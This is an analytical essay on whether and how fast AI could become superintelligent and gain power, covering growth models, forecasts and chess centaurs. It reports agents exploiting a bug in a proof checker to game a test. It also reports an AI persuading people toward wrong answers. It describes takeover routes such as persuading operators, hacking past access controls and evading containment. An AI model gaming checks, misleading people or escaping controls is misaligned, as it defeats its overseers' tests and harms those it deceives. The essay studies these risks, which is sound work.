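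Chalmers shows that the argument can work even if, as some critics hold, there is no single quantity called intelligence. It requires only that some particular ability, such as programming, helps create systems with more of that ability, and that other abilities people care about rise with it. Whether those other abilities would rise is an empirical question, since programming might improve explosively while skill at diplomacy hardly improved. Chalmers suspects that enough abilities would rise together to make the result interesting. He also points out that a system that is poor at something may still be good at designing another system that does it well.

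### Why the human level is unlikely to be a ceiling

A simpler argument for superintelligence, which doesn't depend on a chain of self-improving machines, is that the human level isn't a natural stopping point. As Chalmers says, it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the upper limit of possible intelligence. Human brains have to fit through the birth canal and run on energy from food, but data centres don't. Genewein and colleagues also think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts groups of AI systems as well as single ones.

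Sceptics use a similar idea for the opposite purpose. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises an objection by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who asks why the human level should be a special threshold after which machines suddenly begin to improve themselves. Both points can be right, because if the human level isn't special, AI will probably pass it and may do so without any change of pace.

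Lerchner's abstraction barrier is one decent reason to expect a slowdown around the human level, since a model that learns from people's writing may run out of things to imitate. But training by trial and error, which developers now use heavily, doesn't have the same limit. The "no ceiling" argument makes it likely that AI will pass the human level, but it doesn't help predict how long progress beyond that level will take.

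### Four pathways

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence. AI developers could follow all of them at once, and progress on one would often help the others.

The most predictable route to superintelligence is to keep scaling up computing power, models and data. Over the range that researchers have tested, models' prediction errors have fallen fairly smoothly as these inputs grew, which makes some extrapolation possible, but nobody knows how well lower error translates into new abilities. A system's design can also limit what scaling achieves, because the assumptions that let it learn quickly may rule out some of the best solutions. Even if individual systems stopped improving at about human level, cheaper computing would keep increasing their number. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the AI "population" could grow about 25-fold a year.

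Another route to superintelligence is a change of method. Developers are already trying to build models that keep learning after training and remember much more, and Genewein and colleagues expect that some of these additions will be necessary even for AGI. A paradigm shift would go further, perhaps with a new architecture or different kinds of hardware. Such a shift is nearly impossible to forecast, and forecasts that leave it out will probably overestimate or underestimate progress.

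Superintelligence might also emerge from groups of AGI systems, such as a fully automated company or a market in which agents trade services. Human organisations need layers of managers partly because a chief executive can talk to only a few people a day, whereas an AI executive could talk to every worker. It is uncertain whether such groups would work well, because small teams of agents have performed unevenly so far.

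The last route is recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Genewein and colleagues include two mechanisms less dramatic than the usual picture of a program rewriting its own code. AI systems can produce proofs, tools and worked solutions that the next generation learns from, much as people learn from textbooks. They can also specialise, and use the resources this saves to specialise further. AI already helps to design chips and writes research code, which are weak forms of recursive improvement. It is an open question whether the loop will speed up or slow down with each cycle.

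### When the loop speeds up

A model that economists use for research in general makes this question precise. Let S be the level of AI software, measured for example by how much useful work it gets out of a given computer, and let E be research effort. The growth rate of S depends on both:

growth rate of S = c × E^λ × S^(−β)

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is the return to effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. If it is lower, doubling the effort less than doubles the pace, because researchers get in each other's way or duplicate work. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find as the software improves. Suppose AI does the research. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same machines, so E is proportional to S. The growth rate of S then becomes proportional to S^(λ−β).

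Each time S doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(λ−β), so it rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. With β = 1, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the one before if λ = 1.2, and about 1.15 times as long if λ = 0.8. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| | λ = 1.2 | λ = 1.0 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 12 months | 13.8 months |
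| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 41.8 months |
| All ten doublings | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20.2 years |

Ten doublings multiply S by about a thousand. In the left-hand column the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into about 7.7 years. This is hyperbolic growth, and the point where S would become infinite is a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the equation must fail before then, and Genewein and colleagues expect such growth to bend into an S-shaped curve. In the right-hand column the feedback loop "fizzles", but S never stops growing and still improves a thousandfold in about twenty years, which is well within Chalmers's "soon after".

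The small difference between 1.2 and 0.8 also explains why informed people can disagree so much. Genewein and colleagues warn that the gap between accelerating and decelerating forces is hard to measure early on and may change later. The model also assumes that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the research effort. That may not be true, because copies of one model share its blind spots and all need computers for their experiments. On the other hand, every copy of a company's best AI researcher is as good as the first, whereas a company that hires a thousand more engineers has to accept weaker candidates as it goes.

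### Thorstad's objections and a reply

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) challenges the growth assumptions in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but rejects the claim that a long period of accelerating growth will leave them orders of magnitude ahead. In one of Bostrom's models, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks that claims like this need extraordinary evidence, and that their defenders have offered very little.

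Fast growth often ends. World population grew so quickly in the mid-twentieth century that a famous 1960 model predicted it would become infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad gives several reasons to expect AI growth to slow too. Good ideas become harder to find. Drug companies got more than forty approved drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. A single slow component can also hold up a whole process, as Amdahl's law describes. And physical limits are getting closer, since the smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

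Thorstad's central example of ideas getting harder to find is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep that pace rose eighteenfold, so research productivity fell. But doubling every two years over that period multiplies the number of transistors by about three million. In the growth model, an eighteenfold rise in effort for that much progress implies a β of only about 0.2 if λ is 1. If the number of chip researchers had grown as fast as the number of transistors, progress would have accelerated sharply. Transistors can't do research, and progress in AI software may be much harder to sustain. Still, the example shows that declining productivity is compatible with an explosion when the number of researchers grows with the technology.

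Genewein and colleagues also note that training eighteen times as many human chip designers takes decades. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run eighteen times as many AI researchers for the same money after about fifteen months. They acknowledge that part of that growth comes from higher spending. Without the extra spending, it would take closer to two years, which is still very short by the standards of human science.

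Thorstad's objection about measurement is harder to answer. Computing power has grown exponentially, but performance in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding has typically improved only linearly. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, which few people would believe. So a thousandfold increase in S might produce only a modest increase in ability.

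Whether growth in intelligence looks exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. In chess, every 400 rating points multiply the stronger player's odds by ten, so linear growth in rating is exponential growth in odds. Walsh's *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) points out that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear on a logarithmic scale. Chalmers agrees, and says that the argument for superintelligence is interesting only for measures that match ordinary judgements of what is far more intelligent. Changing the scale can't remove the difference between the columns of the table, however. Even if each doubling of S adds only a fixed amount of ability, the doublings come faster and faster when λ is larger than β.

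Thorstad is most convincing when he criticizes Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers notes that Turing was better at design than an average person by a fairly small margin, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. This is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with design skill, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still never designed a computer.

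The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and the AI researcher Tom Davidson replied to Thorstad in *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025). They distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, which involves the kind of growth Thorstad disputes, from a weak version that requires much less. They argue that the weak version is far better supported and nearly as worrying for safety. They also offer evidence for the strong version from machine learning and from a growth model in which effort rises with effective compute, as above.

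The distinction between the two versions seems right, and Thorstad gives it some support when he allows that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that takes people "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". Most definitions of superintelligence require a clear lead over humans in nearly every field, and only a few, such as Chalmers's comparison with the mouse, require a lead of many orders of magnitude. Thorstad's paper therefore gives good reason to doubt forecasts of infinite intelligence in eighteen months, but much weaker reason to doubt that machines will become considerably better than people.

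### What could slow progress down

Developers may run short of good training data. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality human text later this decade. Training a model repeatedly on its own unfiltered output makes it worse. Developers seem to have more success when they let a model spend extra computing time on a problem, keep the best answers and train the next model on those. This requires a way to tell which answers are best, so it suits programming and mathematics more than history or management.

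Money is a firmer limit. If spending on AI hardware kept growing 2.5-fold a year, in ten years it would be more than nine thousand times higher, which no economy could pay for unless AI had made it vastly richer. Progress would continue even if investment levelled off. Genewein and colleagues calculate that better chips and algorithms alone would cut the cost of a fixed task at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost less than a thousand in ten years. But the most capable models may need ever more computation, and moving data between thousands of chips can already take longer than the calculations.

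A less familiar problem is how to grade work that is better than any human can do. Training and self-improvement both need a score to aim at, but tests quickly stop being useful, and agents under pressure to score well look for flaws in them. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some agents reported the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop it. If nobody fixes such problems, recursive self-improvement could produce systems that get better at passing tests but at little else.

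People might also decide to slow down. Chalmers thought this kind of defeater more likely than any other, including a limit on intelligence, but he was less sure that a slowdown would last. When he asked cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the U.S. government would not prevent such research, because a foreign power would then get there first. Genewein and colleagues give a similar account of international competition, but add that a serious accident could change what voters and courts will tolerate. A ban like the one Sanders and Casar propose would be a defeater in Chalmers's sense if other countries joined it.

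### The measured pace

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that horizons on its largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and on coding and optimisation they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

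A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year. Thorstad had challenged defenders of the singularity to produce a performance measure that shows consistent exponential growth, and this one does. If the trend continued, models would reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, in less than two more years. That projection warrants caution because a system that fails half the time needs supervision, and because AI does best at work with checkable answers. The trend also doesn't show that recursive improvement is the cause, because spending on computers and staff was growing rapidly over the same period.

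In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn tested a skill more central to AI self-improvement, the ability to pick promising experiments, which researchers often call "taste". On eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent always ran the experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts for comparison. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, and the models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

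This result bears on the objection that waiting for experiments would hold AI researchers back. Needing fewer than half as many experiments has the same effect as more than doubling a laboratory's computers. But the result covers only eight tasks, and choosing experiments within a set task is easier than deciding which problems are worth a year's work.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

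Then on November 29 The News International published *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, in which the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile fully. AI may well save a lot of labour without speeding up overall progress, if writing code was never the slowest part of the work. The tracked index deserves more weight than a remark in an interview, but it describes one company and could be out of date within months.

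### What forecasters expect

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. On these numbers, something most people would call superintelligence would arrive very soon after AI research is automated. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab, which is weak support for such a strong conclusion, especially given what Google DeepMind reported a month earlier.

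The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. But he also gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029, which is remarkably high for a sceptic given that 2029 was only about two years away.

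The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives the most distant dates. Its panel estimated when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. The median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of predictions, said 2047. If AI falls short in even one occupation, that milestone is delayed. The panel also answered in April and May, before the autumn's mathematical results.

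Unlike these forecasts, an older survey directly covered the time between general AI and superintelligence. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked four groups of experts to suppose that machines could do most human professions as well as a typical person, and to estimate how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions soon afterwards. The median answers were 10 percent within two years and 75 percent within thirty. Among the hundred most cited AI researchers the medians were lower, at 5 and 50 percent, and among people who had attended conferences on AGI they were higher, at 15 and 90 percent. Only 170 of 549 people replied. The survey is now mainly useful as a record of what informed people thought before the current methods existed, when most expected superintelligence to follow general AI but few expected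 it to follow quickly.

### Whether there would be any interval

AI capabilities are jagged, so it is doubtful that superintelligence will arrive as a separate event some time after general AI, as the discussion so far assumes. A system counts as general AI only when its weakest important abilities reach the level of a typical person, and by then its strongest ones will be far ahead. The first general AI would then be superhuman at many tasks from the start, as Genewein and colleagues expect.

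Recursive improvement may begin before general AI exists. Chalmers noted that in principle it could start with a system well below human level overall, as long as the system was good at designing better ones. Programming and choosing experiments are among the things AI already does best. An automated AI researcher might therefore come before an AI that can run a small firm or deal sensibly with an upset customer, and it could then help develop the missing abilities.

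How long the interval between AGI and superintelligence lasts depends on which definitions people use and which abilities are the last to improve. If continual learning is the main thing missing, solving it could quickly lift a system from below AGI to far above it, because every other ability would benefit. If what remains is a long list of skills that improve only through slow experience in the world, AI could spend years being superb at mathematics but mediocre at management. Under the demanding standard of Genewein and colleagues, some interval is very likely. Under the wording of the Sanders-Casar bill, there would be none, because human-level performance already counts as superintelligence.

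## How much power superior intelligence would give

Power is the ability to bring about outcomes in the world, which is different from the ability to solve problems. A system could work out the best way to run a country's electricity grid without having any control over the grid. The fear that humans will stop mattering and the fear that they will not survive both assume that a machine far more intelligent than people would also gain power over them.

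### The gorilla problem

Gorillas are much stronger than people, but they survive only where people leave them enough forest. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are. Bostrom had made the same comparison in 2014 and also tried to explain how intelligence would turn into power.

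Bostrom listed six abilities that would matter most: improving one's own intelligence, strategy, persuasion, hacking, technological research and earning money. Most of them are ways to get things that people control. A persuasive system might talk a cautious operator into connecting it to the internet. One that was good at hacking could take over computers and bank accounts, and one that was good at research could develop weapons that nobody else has. Strategy would let a system put such steps in a workable order while opponents tried to stop it. Bostrom thought a system might not need all six at the start, because one good enough at improving itself could acquire the others.

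*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the argument, the "dominance doctrine", in which power goes to whoever controls the machine. In this view, the first country or company to automate AI research keeps extending its lead and uses it to develop military capabilities such as coordinated drone swarms, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. It could then defeat any rival with little loss to itself. A competing "replacement doctrine" holds that AI will take over much human work but won't let anyone prevail over everyone else. The paper collects what people believe, so it is better evidence of how common these expectations are than of whether a lead in AI would work this way.

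Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, said in *Paul Christiano*, an interview by Patel (2026), that on the current trajectory he sees a one in three chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. He also argues that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still have abilities that leave people very little chance of competing with it. If so, a lack of practical experience would be less of an obstacle than it sounds.

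### Culture, tools and numbers

A person alone in a forest has no obvious advantage over a gorilla. For most of our species' roughly 300,000 years, people were hunters and gatherers who had little effect on the planet, although their brains were much like ours. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that modern humans are more powerful because of their knowledge and tools. They write that modern humans are in a sense already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology. If they are right, human power is a poor guide to what intelligence can do by itself.

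This objection is right about individual people, but it is less reassuring about AI. Chimpanzees have had just as long to build a culture but have accumulated very little, so some difference between the two kinds of brain must have mattered. An AI system also learns from a large part of what humans have written, and its owner can run a million copies. If culture and numbers made humans powerful, AI could have a good deal of both.

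Other parts of human culture are harder to inherit. A model can read everything about shipping and still own no port and have no legal right to sign a contract. Heylighen (2026) adds in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that billions of people worked for millennia, observing and testing things, to produce the written record. Now that AI has absorbed most of it, further knowledge will have to come from the world itself, and Heylighen doubts that any AI system could gather it without people and their instruments.

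The gorilla problem therefore shows that a large enough gap in ability can end in complete dependence, but it is very little evidence of how quickly that would happen. Yudkowsky and Soares concede on their book's website, If Anyone Builds It, that gains in intelligence may not always translate directly into power. But they argue that bottlenecks are no reason to expect AI to get stuck near the human level, since humans reached the Moon despite the many limitations of their own intelligence.

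### Who controls the access

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path to disaster into two steps. In the first, AI systems become more capable and so gain power. In the second, that power leads to a loss of human control. People who worry about superintelligence tend to think nobody can prevent the first step, so they concentrate on giving powerful systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent capable systems from gaining much power.

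They would do this largely with methods engineers already use. The principle of least privilege gives each user or program only the access its task requires. A hospital, for example, might let an AI system read its stock lists but not spend its money. Monitoring can alert a person when the system behaves oddly, and a circuit breaker can stop it automatically. Designers can also make important actions reversible. None of these methods requires a person to approve every decision. Narayanan and Kapoor think such a requirement would either remove most of the benefit of automation or lead the person to approve decisions without really checking them.

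They expect companies to accept such limits because poorly controlled AI is bad for business. Their best example is self-driving cars, where Waymo had a strong safety culture and came to lead the industry, while Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind. They admit that market forces worked much less well in social media, where it is hard to trace a harm to a particular product. They also exclude military AI from their analysis, which is a very large exception because much of the dominance doctrine is about weapons, and an army at war has strong reasons to give its best systems more access.

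The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the idea that people will be careful. It cites an untested update to Grok, a chatbot built into a major social network, after which Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company briefly took it down, then put it back, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. Narayanan and Kapoor predict slow adoption mainly for high-consequence tasks, and the stakes are lower for a chatbot than for a nuclear reactor. Still, the episode is good evidence that public embarrassment alone doesn't make companies cautious.

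A more basic difficulty is that access controls are mostly software. An AI agent has already found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, and a system much better at hacking than its guards may not need anyone to give it access. Defenders can use the same systems to find and repair flaws first, as that agent's developers did. Whether the limits hold may then depend on the defenders having an AI that they can trust and that is as good as the one they are trying to contain.

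### The limits of any intelligence

Some limits would hold even if nobody tried to restrict AI. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds, the most basic of which is physics. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules or so. A perfect computer running on the brain's 20 watts could therefore erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each operation erases one bit, that is about 70,000 times Bostrom's estimate of the brain's processing speed. Physics also limits how fast signals travel and how much information fits in a given space, but these limits are also very far above what the brain achieves.

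A superintelligence would sooner be limited by the pace of events and the difficulty of handling matter. Even with a perfect design for a power station, it would need steel and have to wait for the concrete to set. People can partly control some of these delays. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) discuss the common point that clinical trials, rather than drug discovery, slow medicine down. They argue that the analysis should start there, because people may be able to make trials faster, perhaps by running some tests in computer simulations.

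Lack of knowledge also limits what a superior intelligence could do. In a chaotic system, small errors in a forecast can grow exponentially, so even large gains in measurement precision extend the forecast only modestly. If errors double every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely keeps the forecast useful for about twenty days longer, because a thousandfold is about ten doublings. Another thousandfold improvement adds only another twenty days.

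Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Mathematicians have proved that the time any method needs to play chess perfectly grows exponentially with the size of the board. For the ordinary board, Heylighen assumes about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, which gives 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible games. That is more than the number of particles in the universe, so no computer could ever examine them all.

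Chess programs beat every human without playing perfectly, because winning requires only better moves than the opponent's. With 30 choices at each turn, looking ten turns ahead means considering about 590 trillion sequences. If a program can judge positions well enough to keep only the three most promising moves each time, the number falls to 59,049. The mathematical limit on chess applies to a method that must play perfectly from every position. Airlines similarly can't find the perfect schedule in general, but they use very good ones.

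The limits set by logic often have little practical effect for a similar reason. Turing's proof about programs that may never stop, for example, doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program will stop. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor disprovable, but mathematicians have continued to prove new theorems since then.

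These limits all apply to people too, so they don't show how close humans are to reaching them. Genewein and colleagues say that superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, but that we can't easily work out from the limits whether it could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing.

### Where extra reasoning may not help

Heylighen argues that human intelligence is already fairly close to the limit for many important problems. More computing power helps greatly with well-structured tasks, such as proving theorems. But societies, markets and ecosystems are uncertain because of chance and missing information, so thinking harder adds little once a forecaster has used all the reliable information. For example, no system could predict exactly who will commit which crime and when, because nobody has data on what each person is feeling from minute to minute.

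Heylighen also argues that a machine could never remove every obstacle to its goal. Replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but brings rust, replacing metal with concrete brings concrete rot, and so on without end. This is a good objection to an imagined machine that plans for everything before it acts. It is weaker against a machine whose goal is only to get ahead of its rivals, since people and governments have gained a great deal of power while leaving most obstacles in place.

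The point about missing information is more serious, and Narayanan and Kapoor derive a testable prediction from it. They expect that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform" trained humans, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Both abilities matter for Bostrom's argument, because persuasion is on his list and strategy depends on anticipating what others will do.

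### Experiments on persuasion

In many tests of AI persuasion, participants give up little or nothing if they are persuaded. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise one set of tests, from *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, in which some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim and others could give a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity without any persuasion, so these tests show little about whether AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

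Two experiments published in 2025 compared AI with human persuaders. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate assigned positions online against either another person or GPT-4. Some debaters received basic facts about their opponent, such as age and political leaning. Excluding ties, GPT-4 with these facts was more persuasive than human debaters 64.4 percent of the time. Without them, it did not do significantly better than people.

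*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, by Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, came closer to testing the role of self-interest. The study had 1,242 participants and used an online quiz that paid for correct answers. A persuader, either a person who earned a bonus for success or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to steer each quiz taker toward a right or wrong answer. Quiz takers gave the intended answer about 68 percent of the time with Claude and 60 percent with human persuaders. When steering toward wrong answers, Claude reduced accuracy by about 15 percentage points and human persuaders reduced it by about 8.

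Claude was therefore better than the human persuaders at making people lose money, but it did this by misleading them about facts, not by getting them to knowingly act against their own interests. The stakes were also only a few quiz answers, and the human persuaders were ordinary participants rather than professional negotiators or con artists. The results make it hard to claim that the average person is nearly as persuasive as possible, but they don't settle the prediction about trained people and serious stakes. The models tested are also much older than today's best.

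### Forecasting contests

Forecasting is easier to score, because the outcomes eventually become known. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best AI programs on the same questions. In the table, a negative score means the professionals did better, and zero would mean the teams tied. The scores come from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

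| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Statistically significant human lead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals were clearly ahead of the bots. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of these contests, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of −28.63 to −11.41 for the gap in scores, where negative values favor the professionals. By the summer of 2026, ten professionals led the top ten bots by only 0.26 points. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time. Four professionals still beat every bot, but professionals held only six of the top ten places, down from nine the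 season before.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) similarly reported that the leading systems were about as accurate as superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark, but it did not establish that any of them was better. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he now thinks they are close, and notes that AI agents held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer cup. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the public leaderboard supports the claim.

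Critics suspect that some systems on ForecastBench largely copy the prices in prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. The benchmark shows forecasters the current price on some questions, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Good Judgment employs superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but the problem is real. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark had reliably beaten the market price. These included the superforecasters' median forecast, so copying can't explain why AI has failed to pull ahead of people. Market prices may already be close to the limit of forecasting accuracy, or the test may be too small to detect a modest advantage.

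Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (August 2026) tries to estimate how much forecasting could still improve. One of its three methods uses chess. When a computer first beat the world champion in 1997, a one-pawn handicap was enough to put the human ahead. The handicap is now about 2.4 pawns, so the best human play was further from perfect than anyone could have known from that first defeat. For forecasting, suppose a market puts the chance of an event at 50 percent, and the event later happens. The blog estimates that the best possible AI would, on average, have put the chance at between 54 and 62 percent. These estimates depend on very rough conversions, including one from pawns to forecasting scores, but they suggest only modest gains over the market.

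A small advantage can still bring power if a system can use it repeatedly. Someone who wins 54 percent of even-money bets, and stakes 8 percent of their money each time, will typically have about 25 times as much after a thousand bets. In a real market, other traders would notice and prices would move, so a system couldn't keep winning at that rate as its stakes grew. An advantage in war or diplomacy is harder to repeat, because there are far fewer comparable decisions.

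No contest has yet clearly refuted the prediction about forecasting. But AI was far behind the professionals in mid-2025 and roughly level with them a year later. That would be expected whether AI has reached a ceiling or is about to pass the human level, and the change between spring and summer of 2026 was too small to show which.

### The argument in late 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor still hold their view but have made it more conditional. In September 2025, they wrote in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that the core of their thesis was its account of cause and effect between AI and society. They saw no need to look further ahead because they rejected a fast takeoff. In July 2026, Narayanan told a machine-learning conference, in a talk titled *What will be left for us to work on?*, that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive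 self-improvement. He now hopes for a "co-superintelligence" of humans and AI working together.

In their latest statement, from November, Kapoor and colleagues call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the technology will. They criticise AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest opponents for assuming that superintelligence would simply remove such bottlenecks. They also report that when AI agents attempted open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This result fits poorly with *TasteVal*, in which a model chose experiments more efficiently than human experts, though those experiments were for tasks that people had already set.

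*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, expects events to refute Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion. That may well happen with forecasting, but nobody seems to have run the right test for persuasion yet. The reply concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to the truth on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but objects that this question is too small, because AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has.

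Much of the remaining disagreement is about how quickly AI will improve. If it improves gradually, companies and governments can tighten or loosen a system's access as they learn what it does. But if it becomes far more capable within a few months, they may still be relying on limits designed for a much weaker system. Narayanan's framework explicitly makes an exception for such a jump, and Christiano thinks there is a one in three chance of something like it within a year.

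## Whether human work would still matter

A superintelligence could have very little power over people and still leave them with nothing useful to do at work. In the economic sense, human irrelevance means that human contributions no longer improve what the economy produces. This differs from unemployment, because people could keep their jobs while adding nothing, or lose them to a machine that would have done better with their help.

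### An exact definition

Under the "human obsolescence" definition that Genewein and colleagues mention, people are obsolete when an AI system performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of people. The definition is about general intelligence, but the same test works for a single task, such as reading X-rays.

A machine that beats people doesn't automatically make them obsolete. A proofreader who could never write a novel can still improve one. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a survey of chess research, therefore separate two kinds of gain:

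augmentation = P(H + A) − P(H)

synergy = P(H + A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

Augmentation is how much better people do with the machine than without it, while synergy is how much better the team does than the better of the two partners alone. If people are obsolete, there is no synergy, although augmentation may be enormous. So a study in which doctors do better with AI than without it doesn't show that the doctors contribute anything.

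Genewein and colleagues decided not to define superintelligence this way, partly because they think the definition could lead readers to conclude, wrongly, that people would no longer be needed. Even if people had no thinking left to contribute, they would still be needed to get results from the system that people find useful and worthwhile. This is true, but people can choose what gets made without being paid for it, as customers do when they order in a restaurant. Production would still serve human purposes as long as people stayed in charge of it, but directing it would give very few of them a job.

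### Human-computer teams in chess

Chess players have long worked with machines that can beat them. Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A year later Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which a player consults a computer during the game, and "freestyle" tournaments later let teams combine several people and programs. Shoresh (2024) recounts in *Modeling the Centaur* that human-machine teams, called centaurs, outperformed both the best people and the best programs in these tournaments between 2005 and 2008. People therefore still contributed to the strongest chess for about a decade after Deep Blue's victory.

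The human partners mostly helped by managing the engines rather than by playing better chess. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) explains that the human usually decided which engine to follow when they disagreed. Ciancarini and Pareschi cite tournament research in which players' ordinary chess strength predicted results less well once they had strong engines, while skill at choosing and tuning the engines began to matter. The engines then became so strong that this help added little. Researchers later combined up to ten versions of AlphaZero, each with its own style of play, into one system that switches between them without human help and plays better than AlphaZero alone.

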